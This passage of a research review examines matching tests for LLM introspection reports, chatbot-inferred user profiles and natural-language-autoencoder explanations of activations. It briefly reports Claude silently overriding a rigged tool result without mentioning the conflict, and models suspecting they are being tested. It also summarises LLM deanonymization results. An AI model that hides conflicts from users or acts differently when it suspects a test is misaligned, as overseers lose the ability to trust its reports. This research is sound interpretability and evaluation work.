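Ferrara also showed that the test could detect an accurate report. A copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained to report this kind of alteration, correctly identified all 100 altered trials and all 100 shams. The alterations were ones it had not seen in training. A perfect score has no finite d′, so its d′ of 5.15 is the value for 99.5 hits and half a false alarm. The information was also present in models without this training. Simple classifiers that read the activations of two of them identified altered runs with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. At the later layers Ferrara tested, the classifiers made no errors in 48 test cases.

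The very tight limit on the effect is less impressive than it looks because all 11,216 pairs came from just two models with about 7 billion parameters each. Of those pairs, 7,570 came from Qwen2.5-7B, which said on essentially every trial that nothing had changed. A judge can learn nothing from an answer that never varies, and more trials make the result more precise but don't make the question more sensitive. Qwen's stated confidence, however, was lower after an alteration and separated altered runs from shams with an AUROC of 0.647. A judge who saw the confidence ratings would therefore have beaten chance, even though Qwen's yes-or-no answers were uninformative.

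The comparison across all eight models had only 508 pairs, too few to say much about any one model, and its pooled d′ was zero. Ferrara closely matched the random perturbations for disruption in only one model. In a second, they were about 40% too disruptive, and in the other six Ferrara matched only their size. Counting unreadable answers as no evidence of an alteration, instead of dropping those pairs, changed the d′ for the 11,216 pairs from 0.004 to −0.122.

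### Studies that find more

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, first posted in February 2026) suggests that a model's final answer can leave out information present in its inner layers. The researchers injected a vector representing a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first exchange of a conversation. They removed the vector before asking about the injection, so the model had to rely on whatever trace remained in its stored processing of the earlier text. They also measured the probability of a "yes" directly instead of collecting answers.

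With a plain question, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to only 0.3%, an increase that an ordinary test would have missed. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Injection also raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so some of the effect may not be specific to introspection.

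The document did not have the same effect on every model. It lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Even for Qwen, the best of 24 combinations of question and background text, with 84% accuracy, used meaningless filler and a vague question about whether a concept seemed salient.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also ran a test very close to a matching test. They listed nine concepts in shuffled order and asked the model for the number of the injected one. In the best condition, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. It identified programming 99.9% of the time and death 89% of the time, but never identified cats or bread. This seems to contradict Lederman and Mahowald, who found little sign that models can identify the injected concept.

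This is not a clear case of a model reporting a concept, for two reasons. First, the researchers read the choices from layer 62 of 64, using a tool that translates inner activations into words, and the signal weakened before the model's output. Second, Lederman and Mahowald object that a trace of the injection can persist without the model recognising it. If "death" is still active, the model may be more likely to pick its number on the list, just as it would be more likely to use the word in a poem. An experimenter could check this by having the model pick from the same list for another purpose, such as choosing a topic to write about.

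A tendency to say yes can't explain success at locating an injection. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether models could do this, using a prompt with ten labelled words. The researchers injected a concept at one of the words or did nothing, and the model had to give the word's label or answer "none". They scored the first token of the answer, so they needed no grader and the model couldn't draw on anything it had already written in its answer. The averages below cover six ways of labelling the words. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

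| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" in sham trials |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

With random vectors of the same size, the models scored below 10%. They also did poorly when the researchers wrote the concept in the prompt instead of injecting it. These scores don't apply to concepts in general, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 that each model had located most accurately in earlier trials. Labels also made a large difference. When the labels were digits in a random order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of sham trials.

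Zou and colleagues then searched each model's attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another, for the ones responsible. In each model, a group of 32 "gate heads" influenced whether it reported a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it reported. When the researchers combined the gate heads' output from an injection at one position with the router heads' output from an injection at another, the models reported the router's position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's in 3% to 5%. So separate parts of the model seem to detect a change and locate it. This is compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's results, since a model could detect that something happened at the sixth word without detecting that it was about bread.

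### Why the results conflict

Model size doesn't explain why Ferrara's results disagree with those of Zou and colleagues. The smallest model Zou and colleagues tested had 4 billion parameters, fewer than most of Ferrara's models. Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B, which did no better than chance in Ferrara's detection test but located 44% of the injections in Zou and colleagues' study. Training can't explain that difference either, since the model was the same.

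The tests themselves differed. Zou and colleagues used concept vectors, tuned the strength to each model and selected concepts that worked. Ferrara used other kinds of alteration, so the models in Ferrara's test may have had less to notice. Zou and colleagues also asked for one label, whereas Ferrara asked for a structured answer that Llama often failed to produce in readable form. The question format probably matters a lot, given what Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found, but measuring how much would require an experiment that changed one of these things at a time.

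Training does matter in other comparisons. The base models that Lindsey tested, which had not been further trained as chatbots, raised so many false alarms that they showed no net ability. Some versions of Claude trained to avoid refusals also raised many false alarms. According to Singh and colleagues, Rivera and Africa trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. Ferrara's trained model did at least as well. These results don't show that a model without such training can do the same, because training may create the ability rather than reveal it.

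The researchers also disagree about what success would mean, though this doesn't affect the matching score. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large. The rule could be very accurate without representing anything about the system's own processing, so they want evidence of a separate monitoring process. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting a change inside the model is introspective if the report depends on that change without going through the model's own text and isn't simply a translation of the change into words.

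### A protocol with all the controls

A matching test of internal states could combine the best features of these experiments:

1. Choose the layer and strength using practice concepts, then test on new ones. Group the new concepts into sets of ten that are similarly common and concrete, and inject each equally often.
2. Have a program assign every trial at random to one of the conditions below, in a new conversation each time.
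3. Inject the concept while the model reads an opening passage, then remove the vector before asking about it.
4. Ask the model to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that someone altered its activations, then to name the concept in a short phrase. The rating can reveal information that a yes or no would hide.
5. Show a blind judge the phrase and the ten concepts in random order. The judge picks one and doesn't know whether the trial was a sham.
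6. Repeat the test with several wordings fixed in advance, and report the results for all of them.

| Condition | Alternative explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Sham trial | The model habitually claims that something changed |
| Injection, with a question of the same length about another model | The injection makes the model more likely to say yes |
| Injection, with a request to name any word | The injection makes the word more likely, whether or not the model notices it |
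| Random vector matched for disruption | The model notices disruption, not the concept |
| Prompt telling the model to think about the concept | The model notices anything unusual, including in the text |
| Unaltered copy that reads only the visible text | The text gives the answer away |
| Copy trained to report injections | The test can't detect even an accurate report |

The experimenter should score detection and identification separately. Suppose the model's detection ratings separate concept injections from shams with an AUROC of 0.80, but from matched random vectors with an AUROC of only 0.52. The ratings then respond to disruption but hardly at all to the concept.

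Suppose the judge in an identification test matches 42% of the reports to the right concept, when guessing would give 10%. If the judge also matches 40% of the words the model names when asked for any word, the reports show little beyond a tendency to mention the concept. If the judge matches only 15% of those words, that tendency is a much less likely explanation for the reports. About 70 trials with different concepts would usually be enough to distinguish a 20% success rate from the 10% expected by chance, but distinguishing 20% in one condition from 10% in another takes about 160 trials in each.

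## Testing profiles that AI systems infer about users

A matching test can check a user's profile against either what the user recognises or what the user does. It has to rely on this evidence because an experimenter cannot give a user a known personality the way they can inject a known concept into a model.

### Users pick their own profile

1. Recruit users who consent to the test, and put them in groups of five people with similar ages, jobs and interests. Each person's decoys are the other four profiles in the group.
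2. Have the chatbot write every profile from the same instructions and at the same length.
3. Write a plain description of each user as well, containing only facts that the user told the chatbot.
4. Remove names, employers, places and projects from both kinds of text.
5. Show each user the group's five profiles in random order. The user picks one and marks the sentence that settled the choice.
6. Do the same with the plain descriptions, which half the users should see first. Give no results until everyone has finished.

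The plain descriptions matter because users remember what they have said. Suppose 60% of users pick their own profile, when guessing would give 20%. If 58% also pick their own plain description, the chatbot's inferences add almost nothing to what users had told it. If only 35% did, the inferences would seem to help a great deal, and the marked sentences would show which ones helped.

A good score means users recognise something in their own profile that they don't find in the profiles of similar people. A poor score is harder to interpret because, like Carlson's volunteers, users may fail to recognise an accurate profile.

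### Judges match profiles to later behaviour

1. Choose a cut-off date. Have the chatbot write the profiles from conversations before that date, then lock them.
2. Turn off the chatbot's memory from then on. If it has noted that Ana puts off decisions by asking for one more option, it may start offering her more options, and her behaviour will then fit the profile because the profile shaped it.
3. Ask the developer what the profiles should be able to predict, and decide what to count before anyone reads them. For instance, the experimenter might count how many of the projects Bo mentions he later finishes.
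4. Record each user's behaviour for the next few months, including conversations on topics that hadn't come up before.
5. Show a blind judge one user's later behaviour, as a table, with the five profiles from that user's group. The judge picks the profile that fits.
6. Repeat this with the plain descriptions, and with descriptions by close friends as a positive control.

Held-out behaviour is behaviour the chatbot had no access to when it inferred the profile. Without it, the test mostly measures how well the chatbot summarises. If a user named Bo asked about night shifts in March and his profile mentions night shifts, anyone can match the profile to the March conversation. Matching it to what he does in June is harder, and success suggests that the profile captured something lasting. That could be an interest rather than a trait, so testing on new topics is also useful.

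This test can't check claims about what the recorded behaviour doesn't reveal, such as whether Bo secretly fears failure. It also can't show whether Bo would recognise himself. A developer who claims both insight and predictive value would need to run both tests.

None of the experiments below follows either protocol in full, but several come close to one part of it.

### A thousand unseen posts

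*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) tests profiles inferred from posts on the social network Bluesky. A language model read up to 100 posts by each user, listed what each post suggested about its author, removed duplicates and contradictions, and summarised the rest in a short profile. Li and colleagues then paired each of 200 profiles with five held-out posts and asked the same model whether the person in the profile had written each post. The model answered correctly for about 82.8% of the 1,000 posts, and for about 83.75% of those that other people had written.

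The overall figure is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues don't state how many of the posts were the user's own. If it was one in five, a judge who always said no would have scored 80%. The model accepted 16.25% of other people's posts. Given the overall figure, it must have accepted about 79% of users' own posts if they made up a fifth of the total, or about 82% if they made up half. Its d′ was therefore about 1.8 or 1.9, so the profiles clearly contained information about posts that the model hadn't seen.

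Much of that information may have been about topics. The prompt had the model first check whether the post's topic was related to the user's interests, and only then consider style and tone. In the prompt's worked example, a post about a music festival was rejected because the profile didn't mention music. Li and colleagues don't describe choosing other people's posts to resemble the user's, so the model might have done much worse if the other posts had come from people with the same hobbies. The prompt also had a field for the user's name, which a blind test would leave out.

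The model would be much less useful in a search. Suppose someone has a profile and wants to find its owner among 1,000 users, using one post from each. The model would wrongly accept 16.25% of the 999 other users, or about 162 people. It would accept the real owner about 80% of the time, so only about one in 200 accepted users would be the owner.

Using more posts would reduce false matches. If the model had to accept five out of five posts from a user, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly accept about 0.1 users instead of 162, although it would accept the real owner only about a third of the time. The errors wouldn't be independent, though, because the model would probably accept one gardening post after another from a different keen gardener.

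### Telling seventeen personas apart

In *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, Helm and Dassori (2026) built personas (a form of digital twin) of 17 of the 19 members of the committee that sets US interest rates. Each persona consisted of GPT-4o mini with a member's biography and a searchable collection of the member's public statements. All 17 answered the same 30 questions about monetary policy, and a classifier predicted which persona had given each answer. Random guessing among the 17 would be right 5.9% of the time.

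When the personas had only biographies, the classifier was right 13% of the time on average and did worse than chance on five personas. When each persona could also consult three of its member's statements for each question, the average rose to 48% and the lowest score was 30%. The biographies evidently did little to make the personas differ, so other short profiles may also fail to distinguish users.

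However, this test compared personas with each other and not with the real members. A persona could be easy to identify without resembling its member, for example if it ended every answer with a line of Shakespeare. Helm and Dassori therefore ran another test, in which each persona received the opening words of real statements by its member and completed them. They used a second classifier to distinguish these completions from the real ones. Given three statements for reference, it scored 0.23 on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means always right, which corresponds to being right about 61% or 62% of the time. When it compared two samples of a member's own words, it scored 0.15, or about 57% or 58%.

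A completion can pass this test by sounding like a central banker in general. Neither test shows that a persona is more like its own member than like the other 16. To test this, an experimenter could show judges a member's real answer to a new question alongside five personas' answers, and ask which persona is that member's.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the personas would do well. Helm and Dassori ranked them by how strongly their answers favoured higher interest rates, and the ranking correlated at 0.63 with the members' reputations. But a simple average of each member's statements correlated just as strongly.

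Jeff Schmid had the smallest collection, with 83 passages, and his persona was the easiest to identify, at 93%. Helm and Dassori suggest that the members with the largest collections tend to hold similar views. Another possible explanation is that a persona with few passages to draw on keeps repeating them, which would make it distinctive without making it a better likeness.

### Swapping one user's records for another's

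Another way to check specificity is to swap profiles, replacing a user's information with somebody else's to see whether it works as well. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) reported several such swaps. Its profiles were selections from a user's past records, such as articles and the headlines a journalist gave them, rather than descriptions of the user. A language model received these records along with a new task, such as writing a headline for another article by the same journalist.

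Liu and colleagues measured how much the records raised the probability the model assigned to what the user wrote. They used only records that predated the new task and removed near-duplicates, so the answer could not be among them. The gains below are in natural logarithms per token, averaged over six kinds of task.

| Records given to the model | Gain over no records |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.041 |
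| Similar records from other users | 0.024 |
| The user's own, with the responses shuffled | 0.018 |
| Random records from other users | 0.012 |
| Another user's whole selection | 0.005 |

The user's own records made each token about 4% more probable. Similar records from strangers produced nearly 60% of that gain, presumably because any good example of a headline helps a model write one. Only the remaining 0.017 of the 0.041 gain seems to depend on whose records they were. Without the comparison to strangers' records, a developer could easily have presented the whole gain as knowledge of the user.

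The 0.017 gap may not be typical. Liu and colleagues found suitable replacements for 87.5% of the records and left out the rest, which may have included some of the most distinctive ones. They had also trained their system to prefer records that worked better than similar ones from other users, so a system that chose records only by topic might show a smaller gap.

Liu and colleagues also had three people blindly compare their system's output with a rival system's for 200 headlines and 200 reworded tweets. The judges could consult the user's history. They found the new system's output more consistent with the user's style about 61% of the time and the rival's about 18%, with the rest ties. This wasn't a matching test, because both outputs were for the same user and either could have suited many other people. The researchers could make it one by replacing the rival's output with text their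 system had written for a similar user.

### What people make of their own profiles

In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026) had 20 people at a large organisation export 90 days of their meeting transcripts and work chats. A program called ASPECT used a language model to search these records for evidence of each trait covered by a questionnaire on communication style. The model then answered the questionnaire's 92 items on each person's behalf, using a scale from 1 to 5. The participants answered the same items about themselves, which produced 1,840 pairs of ratings.

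The two ratings were identical 23.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from picking numbers at random. The average gap was 1.39 points, and answering 3 to everything might well have produced a smaller one. ASPECT also tended to rate people more favorably than they rated themselves. On average, its ratings were 1.69 points higher for preciseness and 0.40 points lower for verbal aggressiveness.

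Shang and colleagues give two reasons for this. People edit what they write at work, so they come across as more precise than they feel. The program also gave a low score when it found no evidence of a trait, which is flattering for traits such as a bad temper.

ASPECT was poor at ranking people, which is a bigger problem for matching. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.39 with each person's own ratings across the 92 items, but this figure includes what Cronbach called stereotype accuracy, such as knowing that most people at work are more polite than abusive. The correlations across people were 0.48 for expressiveness and 0.39 for verbal aggressiveness, but only 0.18 for preciseness and about zero for manipulativeness. With 20 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.45 to be statistically significant, so only the one for expressiveness was. For narrower traits and single items,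 the correlations were often near zero.

The participants then reviewed the program's scores next to their own, with quotations from their chats as evidence. Many were impressed, and one thought the program's assessment was better than his or her own. In 17.7% of the reviews, people moved towards the program's score, either adopting it or choosing a score in between. Some had good reasons, such as a quotation that reminded them of a tense meeting.

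But this comparison was unblinded, and people might also move towards a confident score that was wrong. An experimenter could test this by secretly shifting some scores by a point, leaving the evidence unchanged, and explaining the change to participants afterwards. If people moved just as readily towards the altered scores, their agreement would be little evidence that the original scores were accurate.

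In the blinded part of the study, participants ranked three unlabelled replies to each of ten workplace situations. The model wrote one reply using the ASPECT profile and quotations from the person's chats, one using the person's own questionnaire answers, and one using no personal information. Participants ranked the ASPECT reply first 42.5% of the time, the reply with no personal information 32.5%, and the questionnaire reply 25.0%.

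That is a modest success for the profiles, although the difference in ranking between the ASPECT and generic replies wasn't statistically significant. Some of the advantage might also have come from the quotations. The experiment didn't test whether the profiles were specific to each person, because it didn't include a reply based on a colleague's profile, which people might have liked just as much.

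Rating inferences one by one has the same limitation. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 ChatGPT users inferences that a model had drawn from their conversation histories. The users rated 215 inferences and judged 77.2% of them accurate. But they saw no inferences about anyone else, and Forer's participants had rated his stock statements about as accurate.

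### Checking claims against the evidence

Another approach is to divide a profile into claims and look for evidence of each. Li and colleagues did this for 50 of their Bluesky profiles, which contained 1,288 claims. A model from a different developer found support in the users' posts for 88.2% of the claims, leaving about three unsupported claims per profile.

The share can be much higher when a model knows little about the user. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, August 2026) introduced MirageBench, a test with 150 fictional users. A model learned three facts about a user, such as an occupation and a hobby or two, and then did six tasks, including choosing a birthday gift and describing the user's home. Another model sorted the resulting claims into restatements of the facts, reasonable one-step inferences, stereotypes, and inventions.

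All 12 models often went beyond the evidence. They made 143,616 claims in total, and 35% to 49% of each model's claims were stereotypes or inventions. A person who checked 400 of the claims without seeing the labels agreed with the sorting model 95% of the time on whether a claim went beyond the evidence.

The tasks explain part of this. Describing a stranger's home from three facts requires making things up, and 57.8% of the claims in that task went beyond what the facts supported, compared with 27.0% in the gift task. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer from the facts, only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences were wrong. A developer who wants reliable profiles should therefore ask for inferences directly instead of extracting them from creative writing.

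Models made more unsupported claims about users who fit a stereotype, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, than about users who defied one, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. The rates were 44.8% and 37.0%, and all 12 models showed a difference in the same direction. Perhaps a model has fewer stock details to add when the facts about a user are unusual.

A stereotyped profile of the nurse may well be right and help a judge find her, but a profile of the teacher made the same way would point the judge towards somebody else. An experimenter should therefore include people who defy stereotypes and report their scores separately.

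MirageBench counts a model's guess that a software engineer lives in a modern flat as unsupported, even if the guess is right. It also doesn't measure whether claims are specific, so it can't replace a matching test.

Asking a model to check its own claims is a poor way to compare models. Qwen3-8B marked 13.0% of its own claims as going too far, the lowest self-check rate of the 12 models, while the independent check marked 48.7%, the highest rate. Across the 12 models, the two rates had a correlation of −0.60, although that estimate is very uncertain with so few models.

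Real chatbot memories seem to stay much closer to what users say. Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. The histories of 65 users contained a total of 2,050 memory entries. ChatGPT had created about 96% of these entries without being explicitly asked to remember something.

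Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the entries as directly grounded in what users wrote, but this figure is the average share of an entry's words that also appeared in the user's messages or earlier memory entries. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a long history contains most common words. When they compared each entry with only the message that prompted it, the figure was 47%. They could have measured the coincidental overlap by comparing the entries with other users' histories.

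In a separate and more convincing check, GPT-4o rated 77% of the entries as the user's own statements or close paraphrases, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. For example, one user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. Judges could probably match many of these entries to the right users, but mainly because ChatGPT had written down what people told it.

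### Identified by one rare fact

Judges could pick out Deniz by her job alone, and a rare fact can identify a user even when the rest of the profile is false. Suppose Carla's profile contains ten statements. The only true one is that she restores church organs, as one user in 1,000 does. The chatbot invented the other nine, such as that she is impatient, close to her brother and afraid of flying. A judge who knows that Carla restores organs will still pick her over four random decoys about 99.8% of the time.

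Grouping people by occupation would remove this cue, but judges could easily use another rare fact instead. A more general check is to test parts of the profile separately. The experimenter asks a few hundred users which statements are true of them, counts a statement as rare if it fits fewer than, say, 2% of them, and has a different group of judges match each version below. The scores are invented, and random guessing would score 20%.

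| Version of the profile | Judges correct |
|---|---|
| Complete | 95% |
| Rare facts only | 94% |
| Everything except the rare facts | 22% |
| Rare facts kept, the rest taken from another user | 94% |

With these scores, the developer could claim only that the chatbot remembers rare facts. If the version without rare facts scored 50%, that would show that the rest of the profile also contains useful information. The last version tests whether judges ignore the rest of the profile when a rare fact is present.

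Rare facts also make profiles dangerous to handle. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) showed that language models could identify people from text on a large scale. After the researchers removed direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, a model correctly identified 226 of them, or 67%. When it named someone, it was right 90% of the time. It also identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interview transcripts published by Anthropic, as far as the researchers could verify. In another test, the researchers linked forum accounts to professional profiles in a large pool and found 45.1% of the true matches with 99% precision.

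These results are very different from the 162 false matches in the search through Bluesky users. A long history usually contains something distinctive, while a single post often doesn't, and Lermen's system could decline to answer when it was unsure. The forum users were probably easier to find than most, since they had all openly linked their accounts to their real names. Even so, an experimenter shouldn't assume that removing the name makes a profile anonymous.

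### What participants should agree to

A matching test shows one person's profile to other people, so it needs more careful consent than a test in which users see only their own. Profiles may contain sensitive information like that in the memory entries Dash and colleagues studied. About 28% of those entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, most often about what the user wanted. More than half of the users with memory entries had at least one in a specially protected category, most commonly health.

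A user who consents to one use of an inference hasn't necessarily consented to another. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, users rated their comfort with different uses on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.75 for the AI company using an inference to improve conversations, but 2.58 for advertisers using it. Fourteen of the 18 users were uncomfortable with at least one inference about themselves. The researchers let people skip any question and collected only the inferences they chose to share.

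A matching test could offer similar protection by letting users read their profiles and delete statements before anyone else sees them. But users who have read their own profile can't be asked to pick it out, because they will recognise the text. For that test, someone they trust could check the profile instead. Deletions also change which statements the experimenter tests. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, 15 of the 215 inferences were accurate but uncomfortable, and another 22 were inaccurate and uncomfortable. The experimenter should report how many statements users removed and test only those that remain.

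Using invented people as decoys would expose fewer real profiles, but a judge might find the real person simply by choosing the profile least like the others. When Li and colleagues had a model make up users, their profiles varied far less than those from Bluesky. The entropy for country of birth, a measure of variety, was 0.92 for the invented users and 3.61 for the Bluesky profiles. Decoys should therefore come from real users who have agreed to serve as decoys.

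Removing rare facts protects participants and makes the test a better measure of insight. It needs care, because harmless details can identify someone when combined. Li and colleagues' software replaced precise times and places with broader patterns, yet the example profile in their paper still combines a city, two unusual lines of business and several personal interests. Conversations also mention people who never agreed to take part, such as Bo's sister, and the experimenter should remove references to them too.

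The judges, whether people or models, should work without internet access and agree not to identify anyone. Lermen and colleagues avoided testing forum accounts whose owners were truly anonymous, and a matching test has even less reason to use such accounts, since the experimenter already knows which profile belongs to whom. The scores and code are usually safe to publish, but the profiles should stay private unless their subjects have read them and agreed to publication.

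## What a score above chance, or at chance, does and does not show

If judges beat chance and nothing leaked, the descriptions contained some information that distinguishes their subjects. The score doesn't show how much of each description is true, how many of its statements helped the judges, or whether the author needed special access to write it. In recent attempts to translate models' internal states into English, researchers have measured how well the texts identify a state separately from whether the texts are true.

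### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models. The verbalizer receives an activation from the model under study and writes a few short paragraphs about it, which the developers call an explanation. The reconstructor sees only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for a close reproduction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs for three of Anthropic's Claude models and measured the fraction of variance explained:

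FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from activation to reconstruction) / (average squared distance from activation to the mean activation)

An FVE of 0 is no better than always producing the mean activation, and an FVE of 1 is perfect. The three pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Both halves of each pair were first trained on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text the model was reading. This initial training typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 and a readable style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the reward does not require an explanation to be readable or meaningfully connected to the activation.

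Reconstruction is only related to matching, but Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, ran a matching test on a similar system. Chalnev generated a description for each of 1,000 activations, turned each description back into an activation, and checked whether the closest of the 1,000 originals was the one it came from. It was 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. Chalnev comments that this mostly confirms that the cycle works, "not that the descriptions are good".

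In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained two autoencoders on the same small Qwen model. Claude wrote sensible practice summaries for the first and nonsense loosely related to the text for the second. The two reached almost the same fraction of variance explained (FVE), 0.70 and 0.68. When Claude Opus 4.8 checked their claims against the text, it judged 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second's. A description can therefore be almost entirely false and still be nearly as useful for recovering its activation as one with more plausible claims.

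Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 is more truthful. According to Zhang and Turner, 64% of its claims about themes are plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about details. Yet its FVE is 0.61, lower than that of the autoencoder trained on nonsense.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, which announced the method, reports that explanations become more informative as reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that this held for all their measures early in training. Later, reconstruction kept improving, but explanations got worse at revealing when a book was written and at naming a plausible method for a maths problem.

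### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests only whether a text picks out the right activation. They imagine an explanation with two claims about an activation, that it responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The claim about vocabulary may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not make the reconstruction worse, and replacing it with a false claim might make it only slightly worse.

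Another example uses two phrases for Texas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify it, but only the first helps explain how a model got from Dallas to Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Carla's profile had the same problem, since her rare trade was enough to identify her even though most of the profile was invented.

This argument shows that reconstruction can't certify an explanation, but whether the explanations are wrong is a matter for experiment. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested them with a close variant of a matching test with near-twin decoys. For 96 conversations, a model wrote short true accounts of what had happened, then produced up to eight false versions of each by changing one or two claims, such as turning a "reality-shifting" adventure into a "time-traveling" one.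 A judge model read the explanation of one activation from the end of the conversation and picked the account that the explanation supported. In an easier version, the decoys were true accounts of other conversations.

The table shows the share of decoys that the true account beat, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the judge read | Decoys from other conversations | Decoys with one or two claims changed | The same altered decoys, but evidence from the wrong conversation |
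|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 |
| Transcript | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 |

The last column is higher than 0.5 because the editing left traces that helped the judge even without relevant evidence. Denamganaï corrects for this leakage by calculating how much of the gap between that column and a perfect score the right evidence closes. For the explanations, this is (0.615 − 0.563)/(1 − 0.563), or about 12%. It was about 25% for a larger model, Gemma 3 12B. For the transcript it was 99.7%, but that figure is somewhat inflated because Denamganaï kept only altered accounts that another judge had rejected after reading the transcript.

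The explanations worked well for identifying a conversation but poorly for exposing a false claim about it. A developer who reported only the easier version of the test could have badly misled readers about the explanations' usefulness.

### What the developers' other evidence adds

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether editing an explanation could change the model's output, as well as using reconstruction. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at that point mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the words about rabbits to words about mice and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two activations to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme accordingly, usually to "mouse" or "house".

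The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may only have made that word more likely. A further experiment avoids this objection. The prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one, and Claude nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the resulting difference to the activation in the same way, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. Random changes to the activation had less effect.

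Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added difference may have worked like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. If so, the experiment shows that the activation influences the answer, but not that it was a belief. Nor does it show that the original explanation was accurate, because adding "penalty" might have changed the answer whatever the activation originally represented. Small changes to the prompt also altered how often Claude gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

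The stronger evidence comes from methods that could have contradicted the explanations. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and its explanations repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the answer began. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training data and found translated prompts paired with untranslated replies. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that Claude had used an answer worked out earlier. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this.

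These checks confirm particular claims, but a few successes can't show how often such claims are wrong. Šekrst and Geld add that independent checks are hardest to find where people most want explanations, such as when a model may have a hidden goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether explanations could reveal that Claude suspected it was being tested. As expected, signs of suspicion became rarer when prompts were more realistic. But an activation that responded only to how artificial the prompts looked would have produced the same pattern.

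### Information that an outsider could have inferred

A verbalizer may also give a correct explanation while using little information from the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual objection that a verbalizer can succeed by rewriting the text the model is processing. It tested models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in explanations at 14% to 27% of positions. Copying could not have produced it, but a verbalizer might sometimes have guessed it from the hints.

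Other activation readers have done worse. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* examined models that answer questions about activations. When one of them explained why a reasoning model had changed course, its correct answers seemed mostly to repeat nearby keywords. On topics censored in Chinese models, it relied mainly on what it had learned in its own training.

Whether an outsider could have inferred something depends on how capable the outsider is. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the original text, so the explanations contained information that it didn't report when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. An experimenter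 who claims that a description required privileged access therefore needs to compare it with what the most capable outsider available could infer, within any set limit on computation.

### When judges do no better than chance

A score at chance may mean that the descriptions are uninformative, the judges cannot use them, the decoys are too similar, or the test is too small. Suppose judges correctly match about 20% of a chatbot's user profiles to people, which is the chance level with five options. Three measurements would help explain this result: the score for descriptions written by close friends, the rate at which any two judges agree, and the 95% upper limit on the profiles' true score.

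| Friends' descriptions | Agreement | Upper limit | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21% | 26% | The profiles contain little that these judges can use |
| 60% | 45% | 26% | The judges share a misleading cue or stereotype |
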